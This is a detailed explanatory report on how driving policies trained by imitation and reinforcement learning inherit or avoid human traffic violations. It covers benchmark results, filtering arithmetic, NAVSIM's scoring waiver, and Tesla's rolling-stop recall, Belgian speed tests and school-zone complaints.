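Correction can reduce violations that result from copying the expert badly. Chen and colleagues report that their student ran red lights and crashed far less often than CILRS, with rates at least ten times lower in most conditions. The two systems differ in many ways, so correction alone may not explain this, but a teacher that stops at red lights gives the student the right label whenever the student fails to stop.

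When the expert breaks traffic law, corrections from that expert make the learner's violations worse. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and the expert habitually drives at 58. A cloned policy that drives at 50 is making a copying error, so in DAgger the expert would label those moments "accelerate". More rounds would bring the policy closer to 58.

Driver takeovers are an even less direct guide to the law, because people intervene when they feel unsafe, are going the wrong way or lose patience. Among the raw takeovers that Ren and colleagues collected, 35.8% concerned navigation, 33.5% lane changes and 22.3% obstacle avoidance. Traffic signals, braking and everything else accounted for the remaining 8.4%. These shares do not measure how often the cars broke a rule, since a driver who is comfortable speeding has no reason to intervene when the car speeds. A driver may also press the accelerator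 because the car has stopped fully at an empty junction, and the log would record that as a correction.

The scoring network might not detect this, because it learns from recorded paths and the timing of takeovers, not from traffic rules. Engineers could check each correction against traffic law before training on it, or use a program that follows traffic law as the expert, though the second option is easy only in a simulator. Zhang and Cho noted in 2016 that the expert's quality limits the learner's, and suggested reinforcement learning as a way to exceed that limit.

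## What does reinforcement learning add to imitation?

Reinforcement learning lets a policy act and scores the results with a number called the reward. Training then makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely, so nobody has to supply the right action for each situation.

Practice in a simulator exposes a policy to the consequences of its shortcuts, which never appear in recorded data. In the earlier red-light example, the rule of repeating the previous action made only one error in 399 predictions. If a simulator deducts one point for every frame in which the car stands still at a green light, that rule loses 100 points, while a policy that sets off promptly loses almost none.

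DAgger has a similar effect, but an expert labels those frames "go". A policy that learns from rewards has to discover "go" by trying it. If it tries "go" at random in 1% of frames, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 green frames (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At 0.1%, the chance is below 10%, so a policy that copies very confidently may learn little from the reward. The reward also has to cover more than progress, or the policy may learn to set off whatever colour the light is.

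### Adding a reward to human driving

Researchers at Waymo and Google tested the combination on a large scale. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. Their policy received the positions of other vehicles, the map, the traffic lights and the route, not camera images. Training maximised

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] + λ · E[ log π(a | s) ]

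The term with R is the expected total reward when the policy drives. Here s is the situation, a is the action, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The term with λ is behaviour cloning. It rises with the probability the policy gives to the human's recorded actions, and λ sets its weight.

The reward penalised a car only for getting within a metre of another vehicle, or for getting within a metre of the road edge or crossing it. A car 0.4 metres from another vehicle, for example, scored −0.6 at that moment.

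To find hard scenarios, the researchers trained a classifier on about 86,000 labelled segments. It predicted whether a segment would end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove it again in simulation. They then ranked 4 million other segments by this prediction. These are the results for policies trained on the hardest 10%:

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered, relative to human |
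|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Reward and cloning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

A failure is a segment in which the car hit something or left the road. MGAIL is a relative of GAIL, so it trains the policy on its own simulated driving but has no explicit reward for safety.

In the hardest scenarios, the combination had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL, the paper's headline figure, and 55% fewer than plain cloning. MGAIL achieved about half of that improvement over cloning, which suggests that practice in the simulator helps even without a safety reward. Across all scenarios, the combination did slightly worse than MGAIL. It also covered less distance than the human, which gives a car fewer chances to hit something. A small extra reward for progress increased the distance without much loss of safety.

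Lu and colleagues argue that practice makes a policy less vulnerable to misleading correlations, but they measured failures and did not test which inputs the policy relied on.

### Practice in reconstructed streets

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a policy that drives from camera images. From 2,000 hours of human driving, they chose 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision. They reconstructed each clip with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, coloured blobs so that a computer can draw it from new viewpoints. They used 3,968 clips for training and 337 for testing.

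The policy first learned by imitation. Training then alternated between reward steps in the reconstructed scenes and imitation steps on the recordings. The reward penalised hitting moving or fixed objects and straying too far from the human's path or direction. The researchers compared different mixtures of the two kinds of step:

| Reward steps to imitation steps | Collision rate | Average distance from the human's path, relative to imitation only |
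|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% | 100% |
| 2 to 1 | 13.7% | 115% |
| 4 to 1 | 8.9% | 108% |
| 8 to 1 | 12.5% | 136% |
| Reward only | 14.3% | 145% |

The paper emphasises that RAD's collision rate was a third of the 27.0% for VADv2, the best of the other imitation-trained planners it tested. The table gives a fairer comparison because every row used the same network and earlier training. In that comparison, adding rewards reduced collisions by about 60%.

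Gao and colleagues present causal confusion as a reason for using rewards, but collisions could also have fallen because the policy practised recovering from its own mistakes. Testing the policy with false speed readings before and after the reward training would show whether it came to rely less on ego status.

In a follow-up, *RAD-2*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two networks. One, trained to imitate about 50,000 hours of driving, proposes several paths, and the other, trained with rewards, chooses among them. To speed up the simulation, they shifted and rotated the network's overhead representation of the recorded scene to match the simulated car's position, rather than drawing camera images.

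Adding reinforcement learning to imitation lowered the collision rate from 53.3% to 23.4% in 512 test scenarios. Both rates are high because the researchers chose scenarios for their risk. In a separate test of 256 photorealistic scenes, RAD-2 collided in 25.0% and RAD in 28.1%, a difference of eight scenes.

### A benchmark built to expose copying

Zhou and colleagues tested copying more directly with their benchmark, which changes cars' destinations. A search program followed the lanes ahead of each car to find other plausible destinations about as far away as the real one. This turned 3,888 scenarios into 9,096.

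The imitation-only planner, MTR, proposes six paths, and the simulator follows the one that ends closest to the destination. The joint planner adds a policy that uses MTR's internal features and learns from rewards for progress, smooth driving and reaching the destination, and from penalties for getting too close to other vehicles or the road edge.

| Planner | Reached destination | Collided | Left the road | Stuck |
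|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Reward only | 4.1% | 32.8% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Joint | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

The joint planner hardly ever got stuck, but it collided or left the road in 49.1% of scenarios, twice as often as the imitation-only planner. Multiplying the penalties by five did not make these failures less frequent overall. "Stuck" here includes any car that neither arrived nor crashed, even one that drove somewhere else.

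The comparison does not isolate the effect of rewards either, because the joint planner receives the destination as an input and MTR does not. Reward training added 19 percentage points to the completion rate with the new destinations but only 7 with the original ones. This difference would be expected if MTR had been continuing its past motion, but also if it lacked information about where to go. A fairer test would give the destination to an imitation-trained planner too.

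### Practice without rewards

Some of the benefit may come from practice in the simulator rather than from rewards. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) took third place in an NVIDIA driving challenge without reinforcement learning. They started with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and let it drive in AlpaSim, a simulator built from reconstructed scenes. As in DAgger, a program with access to the map then labelled the situations openpilot reached with a path back to the right position on the road.

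A policy trained only on human recordings scored zero in 91 of 433 test scenes, mostly because the car left the road or its route, or caused a collision. Adding the corrections reduced the number of zero scores to about 35. The whole process took about 36 hours on a single graphics processor. Reinforcement learning, the researchers note, needs a large amount of simulated driving.

However, the corrections mainly taught steering. Hand-written rules controlled the speed, and without the rule for following the vehicle ahead, 103 scenes scored zero. A program can easily calculate a path back to the middle of a lane. Rewards are probably more useful where the right action is harder to specify, such as when merging into heavy traffic.

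### What simulators and rewards leave out

The simulations used by Lu and colleagues and for RAD replay recorded traffic, as NAVSIM does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls such traffic "completely indifferent to your actions". Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures of their combined policy. In 15 of them, another vehicle hit the car because the car had departed from the recording. The same was true of 6 out of 40 failures for MGAIL.

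Reinforcement learning can also teach bad habits. RAD's training makes the car more likely to accelerate in situations where another vehicle has hit it from behind. Replayed traffic doesn't react to the car, so the car could learn to speed up for a following driver who would have braked in reality.

Simulated traffic controlled by a learned model can react to other vehicles, but not always realistically. Schofield and colleagues found that forcing the car to follow its recorded path disturbed the vehicles that influenced it most. Those vehicles' realism scores changed by an average of 0.042, compared with 0.025 for the vehicles that the standard test evaluates. The researchers propose making some vehicles follow recordings during training, so that the simulator learns to respond to vehicles it does not control.

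The RAD paper lists three weaknesses in the reconstructed scenes that supply its simulated sensor data: pedestrians, poor light and views that the original cameras never captured. Pedestrians are especially important because a policy trained with badly rendered ones may react less well to real ones. *REAP* (2026), which transfers a parking policy from reconstructed scenes to real cars, also notes that a planned path may require movements that a real car cannot make.

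The self-driving company Waabi rates its simulator 99.7% realistic, based on its own comparison of simulated and real drives. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), other companies do not share similar measurements.

A reward can also leave out something important. When RAD was trained without the penalty for hitting moving objects but with the other three penalties, its collision rate was 23.8%, no better than with imitation alone. The full reward did not cover comfort, and the policy trained with the best mixture of reward and imitation changed speed more jerkily than the one trained with imitation alone.

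Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AXE*, describe another entry in NVIDIA's challenge, a driving policy trained first by imitation and then with rewards. They warn that the policy can run a red light because its training labels omit the state of traffic lights.

### Reinforcement learning in deployed cars

Waymo uses reinforcement learning to train the system that drives its robotaxis. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a loop in which the system practises in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties, and an AI evaluator called the Critic judges its driving. Waymo (2026) reports billions of miles of simulated driving. A separate layer in the car checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

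Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That figure reflects the whole system, including its sensors, maps and safety checks, so it does not show how much reinforcement learning contributes.

Tesla gives less detail. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 'Lite' Release Notes* (2026) lists reinforcement learning among the improvements that Tesla transferred from newer cars to older ones. For version 15, released in November 2026, Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions and credits a new network for processing camera images. The company has not defined a critical intervention or said what it compared version 15 with, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026).

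NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes AlpaGym, an open-source system for reinforcement learning in simulated driving. Outside researchers can use it to run more controlled tests.

### Why developers keep the imitation term

A policy trained only on rewards can drive in ways that people find odd. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, such a policy swerved and accelerated abruptly. In one scenario, it slowed down in the middle of a junction and another vehicle hit it from behind. Nobody has written a reward that covers everything people expect of a driver, but a policy can learn many of those expectations through imitation without anyone listing them.

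Imitation also keeps the car close to the recorded path, where replayed traffic still behaves plausibly, and gives the policy a reasonable starting point, so that its random attempts have some chance of success. Lim and colleagues therefore keep their 48.3 million imitation-trained parameters fixed and train about half a million new ones. They also penalise the policy for choices that differ from the original policy's.

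Imitation can undo some of the safety gained from reinforcement learning. In the RAD-2 experiments, using rewards to adjust the network that proposes paths reduced the collision rate from 53.3% to 28.7%, but the car made less progress. Adding more imitation restored the progress but raised the collision rate to 40.3%. The policy did well on both measures only after the network that chooses among the paths had also learned from rewards.

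A driving policy may not need human demonstrations to score well. *TerraTransfer* (2026) trained a camera-based policy to follow a teacher that had learned by self-play, driving among copies of itself. The policy scored 0.490 on 88 reconstructed scenarios, while the best imitation-trained planner scored 0.360. This score does not measure whether human drivers could predict what the car would do.

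The imitation term also preserves human habits that the reward does not address. For example, a reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road does not train a car to stop fully at an empty junction. The car's behaviour there depends on the imitation term, which trains it to roll through if the recorded drivers did.

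## Why would a faithful imitator break traffic law?

Because the imitation loss rewards only agreement with the recorded drivers, a policy lowers it by committing any violation that most of them commit. Suppose that 80% of recorded drivers roll past a stop sign at 5 mph and the other 20% stop. If nothing in the policy's input shows which drivers will stop, what it learns depends on the training method:

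- With squared error, the best single speed is the mean, 0.8 × 5 = 4 mph.
- With absolute error, it is the median, 5 mph.
- A policy that estimates the probability of each action and takes the likeliest one rolls every time.
- A policy that draws an action at random from those probabilities rolls 80% of the time.

None of these policies stops reliably.

Drivers are much more likely to stop fully when another vehicle is crossing than when the junction is empty. A policy that imitated them without causal confusion would therefore stop for traffic and roll through empty junctions.

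### How often people speed and roll through stop signs

Most American drivers speed when traffic allows it. *National Traffic Speeds Survey III* (2018), by the US road safety agency NHTSA, reports vehicle speeds measured across the country in 2015. On limited-access roads such as freeways, 68% of traffic exceeded the limit, compared with about 56% on arterial roads and about 58% on smaller collector roads. Between 16% and 19% of traffic was at least 10 mph over the limit.

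British drivers speed less than American drivers. In 2024, 44% of car drivers in Britain exceeded the limit on motorways, 43% on 30 mph roads and 9% on national-speed-limit single carriageways, according to Road Safety GB's *Speed limit compliance increases in 2024* (2025). A policy that copied the median speed at the measured sites would therefore obey the limit in Britain but break it in the United States.

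These figures probably overstate how much speeding a company's recordings contain. The British figures come only from places without junctions, sharp bends or speed cameras (*Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*), whereas ordinary recordings include queues and slow turns. But Waymo's research in San Francisco and Phoenix also found that human drivers broke the speed limit about half the time, according to a 2023 column in The Straits Times.

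Full stops at stop signs are even less common. Reporters for NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads* filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five junctions. About 24% stopped fully, nearly 71% rolled through and 5.5% did not stop at all. Five junctions in one state are a small sample, but the figures come from observed behaviour rather than drivers' recollections.

Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk is credited with the figure that over 95% of drivers creep through stop signs. The figure does not appear in *Cars that learn from humans*, the book's account of Tesla's imitation-trained planner, or in Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach*, which covers a preview Isaacson wrote for CNBC. The Teslarati article does mention that regulators were studying whether self-driving cars may creep as people do.

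Tesla's head of Autopilot software, Ashok Elluswamy, made a stronger claim during a demonstration in August 2023, saying that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs, according to Kothari's *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (2023). Elluswamy cited Tesla's own data, but the report does not define a stop. A car's log can show a speed slightly above zero when a person watching a video would have counted a stop, which might explain part of the gap between 0.5% and 24%. The Connecticut count supports the weaker claim that most drivers roll through stop signs.

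Running a red light is different because drivers seldom do it at any given light. Alaniz (2024) reports in *Nearly 50 Percent of Drivers Admit to Speeding 15 MPH or More* that 27% of drivers admitted to it in a survey by the motoring organisation AAA, but that figure doesn't measure what share of red lights they ran. A policy that copies the usual action should therefore stop at red lights, and if it fails to, poor imitation is a more likely explanation than faithful imitation.

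### How strict a filter has to be

The usual reply is that companies train only on good driving. Suppose there are 1,000 clips of stop signs, with 800 rolls and 200 full stops. Graders keep every full stop and reject a fraction r of the rolls. For rolls to make up 5% of the remaining clips, r has to satisfy

800(1 − r) / [800(1 − r) + 200] = 0.05

If rolls are to make up no more than 5% of the remaining data, the graders can let through at most 800(1 − r) = 0.05 × 200 / 0.95 ≈ 10.5 of the 800 rolls, where r is the share they reject. They must therefore reject about r = 1 − 10.5/800 ≈ 98.7%. Even if they reject 90%, 80 rolls remain beside 200 full stops, and rolls still make up 29% of the data.

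A policy that always takes the likeliest action needs less filtering, because it switches to stopping once rolls fall below half of the clips. The required rejection rates depend heavily on how many drivers stop in the first place:

| Drivers who stop fully | Rolls to reject to reach 50% | Rolls to reject to reach 5% | Clips left out of 1,000, at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% (Connecticut count) | 68% | 98.3% | 253 |
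| 20% (example above) | 75% | 98.7% | 211 |
| 0.5% (Tesla's figure) | 99.5% | 99.97% | 5 |

If Tesla's figure is right, filtering alone would leave almost no stop-sign clips, although a company with a very large fleet could collect more.

The calculation also assumes that graders never reject a full stop. If they rejected half, perhaps because stopping at an empty junction looks hesitant, they would have to reject 99.3% of the rolls to reach the same 5%.

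Even when rolls average 5% of the examples, their share can also be much higher in the situations that matter. Suppose 180 of the 200 full stops were for crossing traffic, and the other 20 and all the rolls happened at empty junctions. Filtering then leaves about 10.5 rolls and 20 full stops at empty junctions, so rolls still make up about a third of the examples there.

### What Tesla's graders looked for

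According to Isaacson's account, Tesla selected the clips it used to train its planner. When asked whether the planner would be only as good as an average driver, Dhaval Shroff, who worked on it, said, "No, because we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Human graders, many of them in Buffalo, New York, assessed video from customers' cars, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". The network began to work well after training on about a million clips.

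A five-star driver is smooth, attentive and safe, and probably does not run red lights. But passengers rarely take off a star for a rolling stop at an empty junction or for driving 70 in a 65 mph zone. To reject footage of speeding, a grader would need to know the car's speed and the local limit, which are hard to judge from video alone. *Cars that learn from humans* mentions no check against traffic law.

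Other details suggest that legality was not the main criterion. Musk made miles between human interventions the team's central measure. On a test drive in April 2023, he intervened only a couple of times, tapping the accelerator when he found the car too cautious, for instance when it yielded too much at a four-way stop. By that measure, a rolling stop that nobody minds is not a fault, even though yielding too much at a stop sign is. Shroff also demonstrated the planner by having it steer around rubbish bins and fallen cones, crossing lane lines and breaking some rules as necessary. A grader who rewards such driving is not selecting for strict legality, though it may well be good driving.

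Musk's comments also suggest that the graders left rolling stops in the training data. According to Kothari, he said in the August demonstration that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. This extra training should have been unnecessary if the graders had already removed nearly all the rolling stops. These accounts date from 2023 and do not include the graders' written instructions, so they cannot show how Tesla selects clips today.

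### Human violations in public driving data

Outsiders cannot inspect Tesla's clips, but they can test public recordings. The nuPlan benchmark includes a speed-limit score, which *Towards learning-based planning* defines as 1 when the car never exceeds the limit, falling towards 0 as the violation grows. *PlanScope* (Xin, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports an average score of 96.47% when the simulated car repeats exactly what the human driver did. The human drivers in nuPlan therefore sometimes exceeded the limit, but the average does not show how often, because many small violations and a few large ones could give the same result.

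*When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reports that a planner called Plan-R1 scored 0.980 for speed compliance after imitation alone and 0.996 after reinforcement learning, in tests where other traffic repeated its recorded movements. Imitation thus left a small amount of speeding, most of which reinforcement learning removed.

*TreeIRL* (2025) describes the people who recorded nuPlan's Las Vegas data as expert drivers operating the test vehicle by hand. They probably speed less than Tesla's customers, so the high score is weak evidence about data from a consumer fleet. Researchers can also bring ordinary driving habits back into the data by including drivers nobody selected. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) does this by adding training examples from the paths of other vehicles near the recording car.

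NAVSIM, a public dataset built from nuPlan recordings, filters for good driving without testing whether it is legal. It removes scenes in which the human driver scores below 0.8. *NAVSIM* (2024) explains that the original score covers collisions, staying on the drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort. The score has no term for speed limits, traffic lights or stop signs. A driver who runs a red light without a near miss therefore passes the filter, while one who stops fully may lose points for progress.

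In *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that after this filtering, the human driver still failed at least one check in NAVSIM's later, stricter score in 12,576 of the 103,288 training scenes (12.2%). Most of these failures are not traffic offences. In 9,982 of the scenes, the driver failed the lane-keeping check by staying more than half a metre from the centre of the lane for about two seconds.

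The more serious failures involve traffic lights (2,156 scenes) and driving on the wrong side of the road (876 scenes). Even these counts overstate lawbreaking. Guo and colleagues also ran the checks on 16,384 alternative paths for each scene, and in 1,057 of the traffic-light scenes every path failed, possibly because the car had already crossed the line or the recorded colour of the light was wrong. In the other 1,099 traffic-light scenes, about 1% of all scenes, the human failed the check and at least one other path would have passed.

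### Scores that excuse what the human did

NAVSIM's revised score does waive penalties that the human driver also incurred. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced the waiver. If m is the planner's result on a check and m_human is the human's result in the same scene, the result that counts is

m̃ = 1 if m_human = 0, and m̃ = m otherwise

A planner that runs a red light normally scores zero for the whole scene. But if the human driver also failed the traffic-light check in that scene, the planner passes the check regardless of what it does. This waiver was still in use in November 2026, when *CodeWAM* (2026) described it as applying to the original recorded scenes but not to the synthetic ones that NAVSIM adds.

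Cao and colleagues give two sensible reasons for the waiver. Some apparent violations are labelling errors, and others are reasonable, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. The 1,057 scenes in which no path could pass support the first reason. But the waiver treats real violations the same as labelling errors, and Cao and colleagues warned that it could hide important failures. The revised score also does not check speed limits or stop signs, so even without the waiver, a planner would not be penalised for rolling through a stop sign.

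The waiver can affect training as well as testing. The planner GTRS-Dense learns to predict how well candidate paths would score, then chooses among them. Guo and colleagues found that when the human failed a check, the program that creates the planner's training labels marked all 16,384 candidates as passing. A planner can therefore inherit a human's exemption from a rule without copying the human's path.

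They tested the effect on lane keeping by measuring the probability that the network ranks a path that passes the lane-keeping check above one that fails it, where 0.5 is chance. The median was 0.71 in scenes where the waiver applied and 0.98 in comparable scenes where it did not. Brief further training on the original labels raised the median in the affected scenes by 0.11 to 0.13 more than the same training on the waived labels did. Lane keeping in those scenes also improved by 2.5 to 3.5 points, but consecutive plans became less consistent, and the overall score did not clearly favour either set of labels.

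Other scores reward resemblance to the human. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) compares a rule-based controller with replayed human driving in 150 complex scenarios from Waymo's public data. Average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was 93.6% for the controller and 93.7% for the human. On two rules that measure closeness to the recorded path, the human scored 100% by definition and the controller scored about 10 points less. A score that includes such rules can penalise a car for differing from the human even when it drives just as well. The human's 6.3% shortfall is not an offence rate, because the rules cover more than traffic law and the speed limits are estimated from the type of lane.

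### Why scripted experts reveal little about this

The CARLA programs that supply demonstrations for much of the research on causal confusion follow whichever traffic rules their programmers included, though they still make mistakes. In *PlanRL* (2026), CARLA's scripted Autopilot had an infraction score of 80%, where 100% means no offences. But these programs don't roll through stop signs because a junction looks empty, unless somebody programmed them to do so.

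A policy that perfectly copies an expert that obeys traffic law would also appear to obey it, but the same training method could produce a policy that habitually speeds when applied to recordings of human drivers. Low violation rates in CARLA show that a method copies its expert well or corrects its own errors, but not that it would produce a lawful policy from an expert that breaks the law. Researchers could test this by programming the expert to roll through a chosen share of stop signs, then measuring how the policy's violation rate changes as they filter the demonstrations.

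## Which human habits have learned driving systems been seen to repeat?

When a car on the road breaks a traffic law that people often break, it is tempting to conclude that it learned to do so from them. Four findings together would show that it did:

1. Human drivers commonly commit the same violation in the same situation.
2. No product setting or hand-written rule produces it.
3. The system correctly perceived the sign, light or road marking.
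4. The violation becomes more or less frequent as the share of demonstrators who commit it rises or falls.

The first finding is weak evidence by itself, because a car may speed after misreading a sign, because its owner chose a faster setting, or because an engineer wrote a rule that allows it. A route-planning error can put a car in the wrong lane, and causal confusion can make it fail to respond to a light that it detected.

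The fourth finding would be the most direct evidence. A company could train two copies of a policy on recordings that differ only in how often drivers roll through stop signs, 80% of the time in one set and 20% in the other. If the copies draw their actions at random from the probabilities they have learned, they should roll through stop signs at about those rates. If the real cause is a misread sign or a written rule, both copies should roll about equally often. The engineers would need to replace the rolls with full stops at similar junctions, because deleting them would leave fewer examples of quiet junctions, which could change the driving for other reasons.

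Outsiders cannot retrain a company's network, so they have to work from recall documents, complaints, road tests and whatever the company discloses.

### What Tesla says about its own network

Tesla has described its training most openly in its case for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that can do most of the driving under human supervision. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, the core of FSD is a neural network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla says the "natural emergent properties" of this learning include avoiding collisions, keeping a safe distance, and handling traffic rules and signals well.

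A network that can learn to obey traffic law from human driving, without anyone programming it to, can learn to break the law in the same way. Selecting "high quality" driving might prevent this, but the filter would have to be very strict, as the last section showed. Tesla's statement therefore makes inherited violations plausible, though it does not show that any particular violation was inherited. Tesla also had a reason to emphasise learning, since it was arguing that regulations written for rule-based systems do not suit FSD.

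According to the same document, Tesla asked regulators to let FSD adjust its maximum speed to the surrounding traffic in certain cases, even above the speed limit it has detected. A car that speeds for this reason is using a function that Tesla chose to include, whatever its network learned from human drivers.

### Rolling stops

The best-known case of a car repeating the human habit of rolling through stop signs came from a built-in function rather than imitation. In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars that could roll through all-way stops, which are junctions where every approach has a stop sign. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) traces the behaviour to a function called "rolling stop", which Tesla had added in October 2020.

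The function worked only when all seven conditions were met. The driver had to have enabled it in the settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. There could be no relevant moving cars near the junction, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. The car needed a clear enough view, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car came to a full stop.

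Tesla met regulators at NHTSA twice that January and then decided to disable the rolling-stop function with a software update. Its notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, describes the same remedy. Neither document mentions retraining a network. The engineers may well have had human drivers in mind when they wrote the function, but the car did not learn the habit from recordings.

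The case also shows that it is risky to infer from a car's behaviour alone that it learned a habit. These cars rolled through empty junctions and stopped when somebody was nearby, as many people do, so an observer could easily have thought they had learned to do so.

In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the test version of FSD. The faults again included failing to stop completely, along with driving straight on from turn-only lanes and not always following speed limits, according to Fortune (2023). Tesla had disabled the rolling-stop function a year earlier, so the incomplete stops probably had another cause. That cause cannot have been version 12's planner, which was trained on human driving, because Musk demonstrated that version six months after the recall.

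Version 12 itself provides better evidence of imitation. Musk mentioned extra stop-sign training, which implies that the system did not reliably stop after learning from ordinary recordings. Most drivers don't reliably stop either, and the car's behaviour apparently changed when Tesla changed the training. However, Musk gave no figures for how often the car rolled through stop signs before and after the change. The network may also have sometimes failed to notice the sign.

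*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports a fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which Tesla's own data confirmed that its driver assistance was on. The system more likely missed the sign or a vehicle than repeated a habit learned from people, because few people pass a stop sign without at least slowing to a roll, and they have a strong reason to stop when someone is crossing. The record does not show whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's other driver-assistance system.

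### Speeding in Brussels

In July 2026, the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be drove a new Tesla Model 3 about 400 km over three days to test FSD on streets with low speed limits. Its *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches in the Brussels region.

Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* gives more detail on the results:

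| Type of street | Places tested | Places where FSD exceeded the limit | Average top speed at those places | Places with a wrong limit on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h zone | 29 | 16 (55%) | 44 km/h | About 90% |
| Residential zone, 20 km/h | 12 | 5 (42%) | About 26 km/h | Two-thirds |
| Cycle street, 30 km/h | 6 | Not given | Not given | All 6 |

The 44 km/h figure is the average of the highest speeds the car reached on the 16 stretches where it broke the limit, though some news reports described it as the car's average speed. The group drove some of the 29 stretches more than once, for 59 passes in total, and scored each stretch instead of each pass. If one fast pass was enough for a stretch to count, the share of passes above the limit could be lower than 55%. On clearly marked stretches with free-flowing traffic, the share of stretches above the limit was 59% and the average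 top speed was almost 46 km/h.

The testers ruled out the most obvious product settings. They used the Standard driving mode, set the speed offset (which lets the driver choose a speed above the limit) to zero, and turned off Contextual Max Speed, which appears to adapt the car's speed to traffic.

The car's display points to a different cause. In many cases, the car read the 30 km/h sign correctly and briefly showed it, then displayed 50 km/h as the limit in force and chose its speed accordingly. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* adds that the change happened within a few seconds and without a new sign. On the same roads, the ordinary sign reader in a Citroën C3 recognised every sign and kept showing 30, so unclear signs are an unlikely explanation.

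The camera therefore read the speed limit correctly, but the system seems to have lost or overruled that reading. An outdated limit in a map could cause this, as could a rule that stops applying a sign's limit too early. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026).

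Imitation could still have contributed, because a network trained on people who drive at 44 km/h in such streets might do the same whatever limit the screen shows. Comparing stretches where the car displayed the right limit with stretches where it did not could separate the two causes, but the display was right on only about three of the 29 stretches. On at least ten of the other 26, the car did not exceed 30 km/h, perhaps because traffic held it back.

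A better experiment would correct the speed limit the system uses and repeat the drives. If the car then kept to 30, the wrong limit had caused the speeding. If it still reached 44, a learned habit would be more likely, especially if measurements showed that local drivers reach similar speeds on the same streets.

Tesla's own study of speeding in Europe does not settle the question either. It covers 708 randomly chosen samples in which FSD exceeded the limit it had detected. Tesla reports that in 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic. An imitator would behave that way, but so would a car designed to match the speed of traffic. If the "detected" limit is the one the car treats as in force, the study would leave out a car doing 44 in a 30 zone that it believed to be a 50 zone.

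On the cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to overtake cyclists, FSD repeatedly tried to do so, and the supervising driver had to stop some of the attempts. Overtaking a cyclist is legal on most roads, so a network could learn the habit from drivers who broke no law and then repeat it where it is forbidden. This would be distribution shift, since the demonstrators did not commit the violation. The car also displayed the wrong speed limit on all six streets, so it may not have recognised them as cycle streets.

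### School zones

NHTSA received a petition on September 23, 2026, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, which drive without a person supervising from the driver's seat, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. It opened a file on October 9 and is considering whether to investigate. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that the petition concerns 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents, with no crashes or injuries.

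Three of the four incidents come from social media videos supplied with the petition. The fourth comes from a complaint to NHTSA, which could be the petition itself. The number of vehicles is also uncertain. Lambert (2026) suggests in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the agency may have counted cars registered for the service in Texas, not all of which are active. The agency has until about January 21, 2027, to grant or deny the petition, and granting it would start a formal investigation.

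A robotaxi has no owner who could have chosen a faster driving mode, so that cannot explain the speeding. But Tesla could have set the speed policy itself, and the file does not show whether the cars had identified that the school-zone limit applied.

An Australian trial of FSD makes the second possibility more likely. During the 100-day trial, described by the University of Queensland (2026), researchers had to intervene more than 90% of the time where a speed limit applied only at certain hours, as in school zones. In one case, FSD slowed down correctly for a school zone, but in the evening, hours after school had finished. A driver who habitually speeds past schools would not slow down then, but a system that cannot work out when the limit applies could both speed during school hours and slow down outside them.

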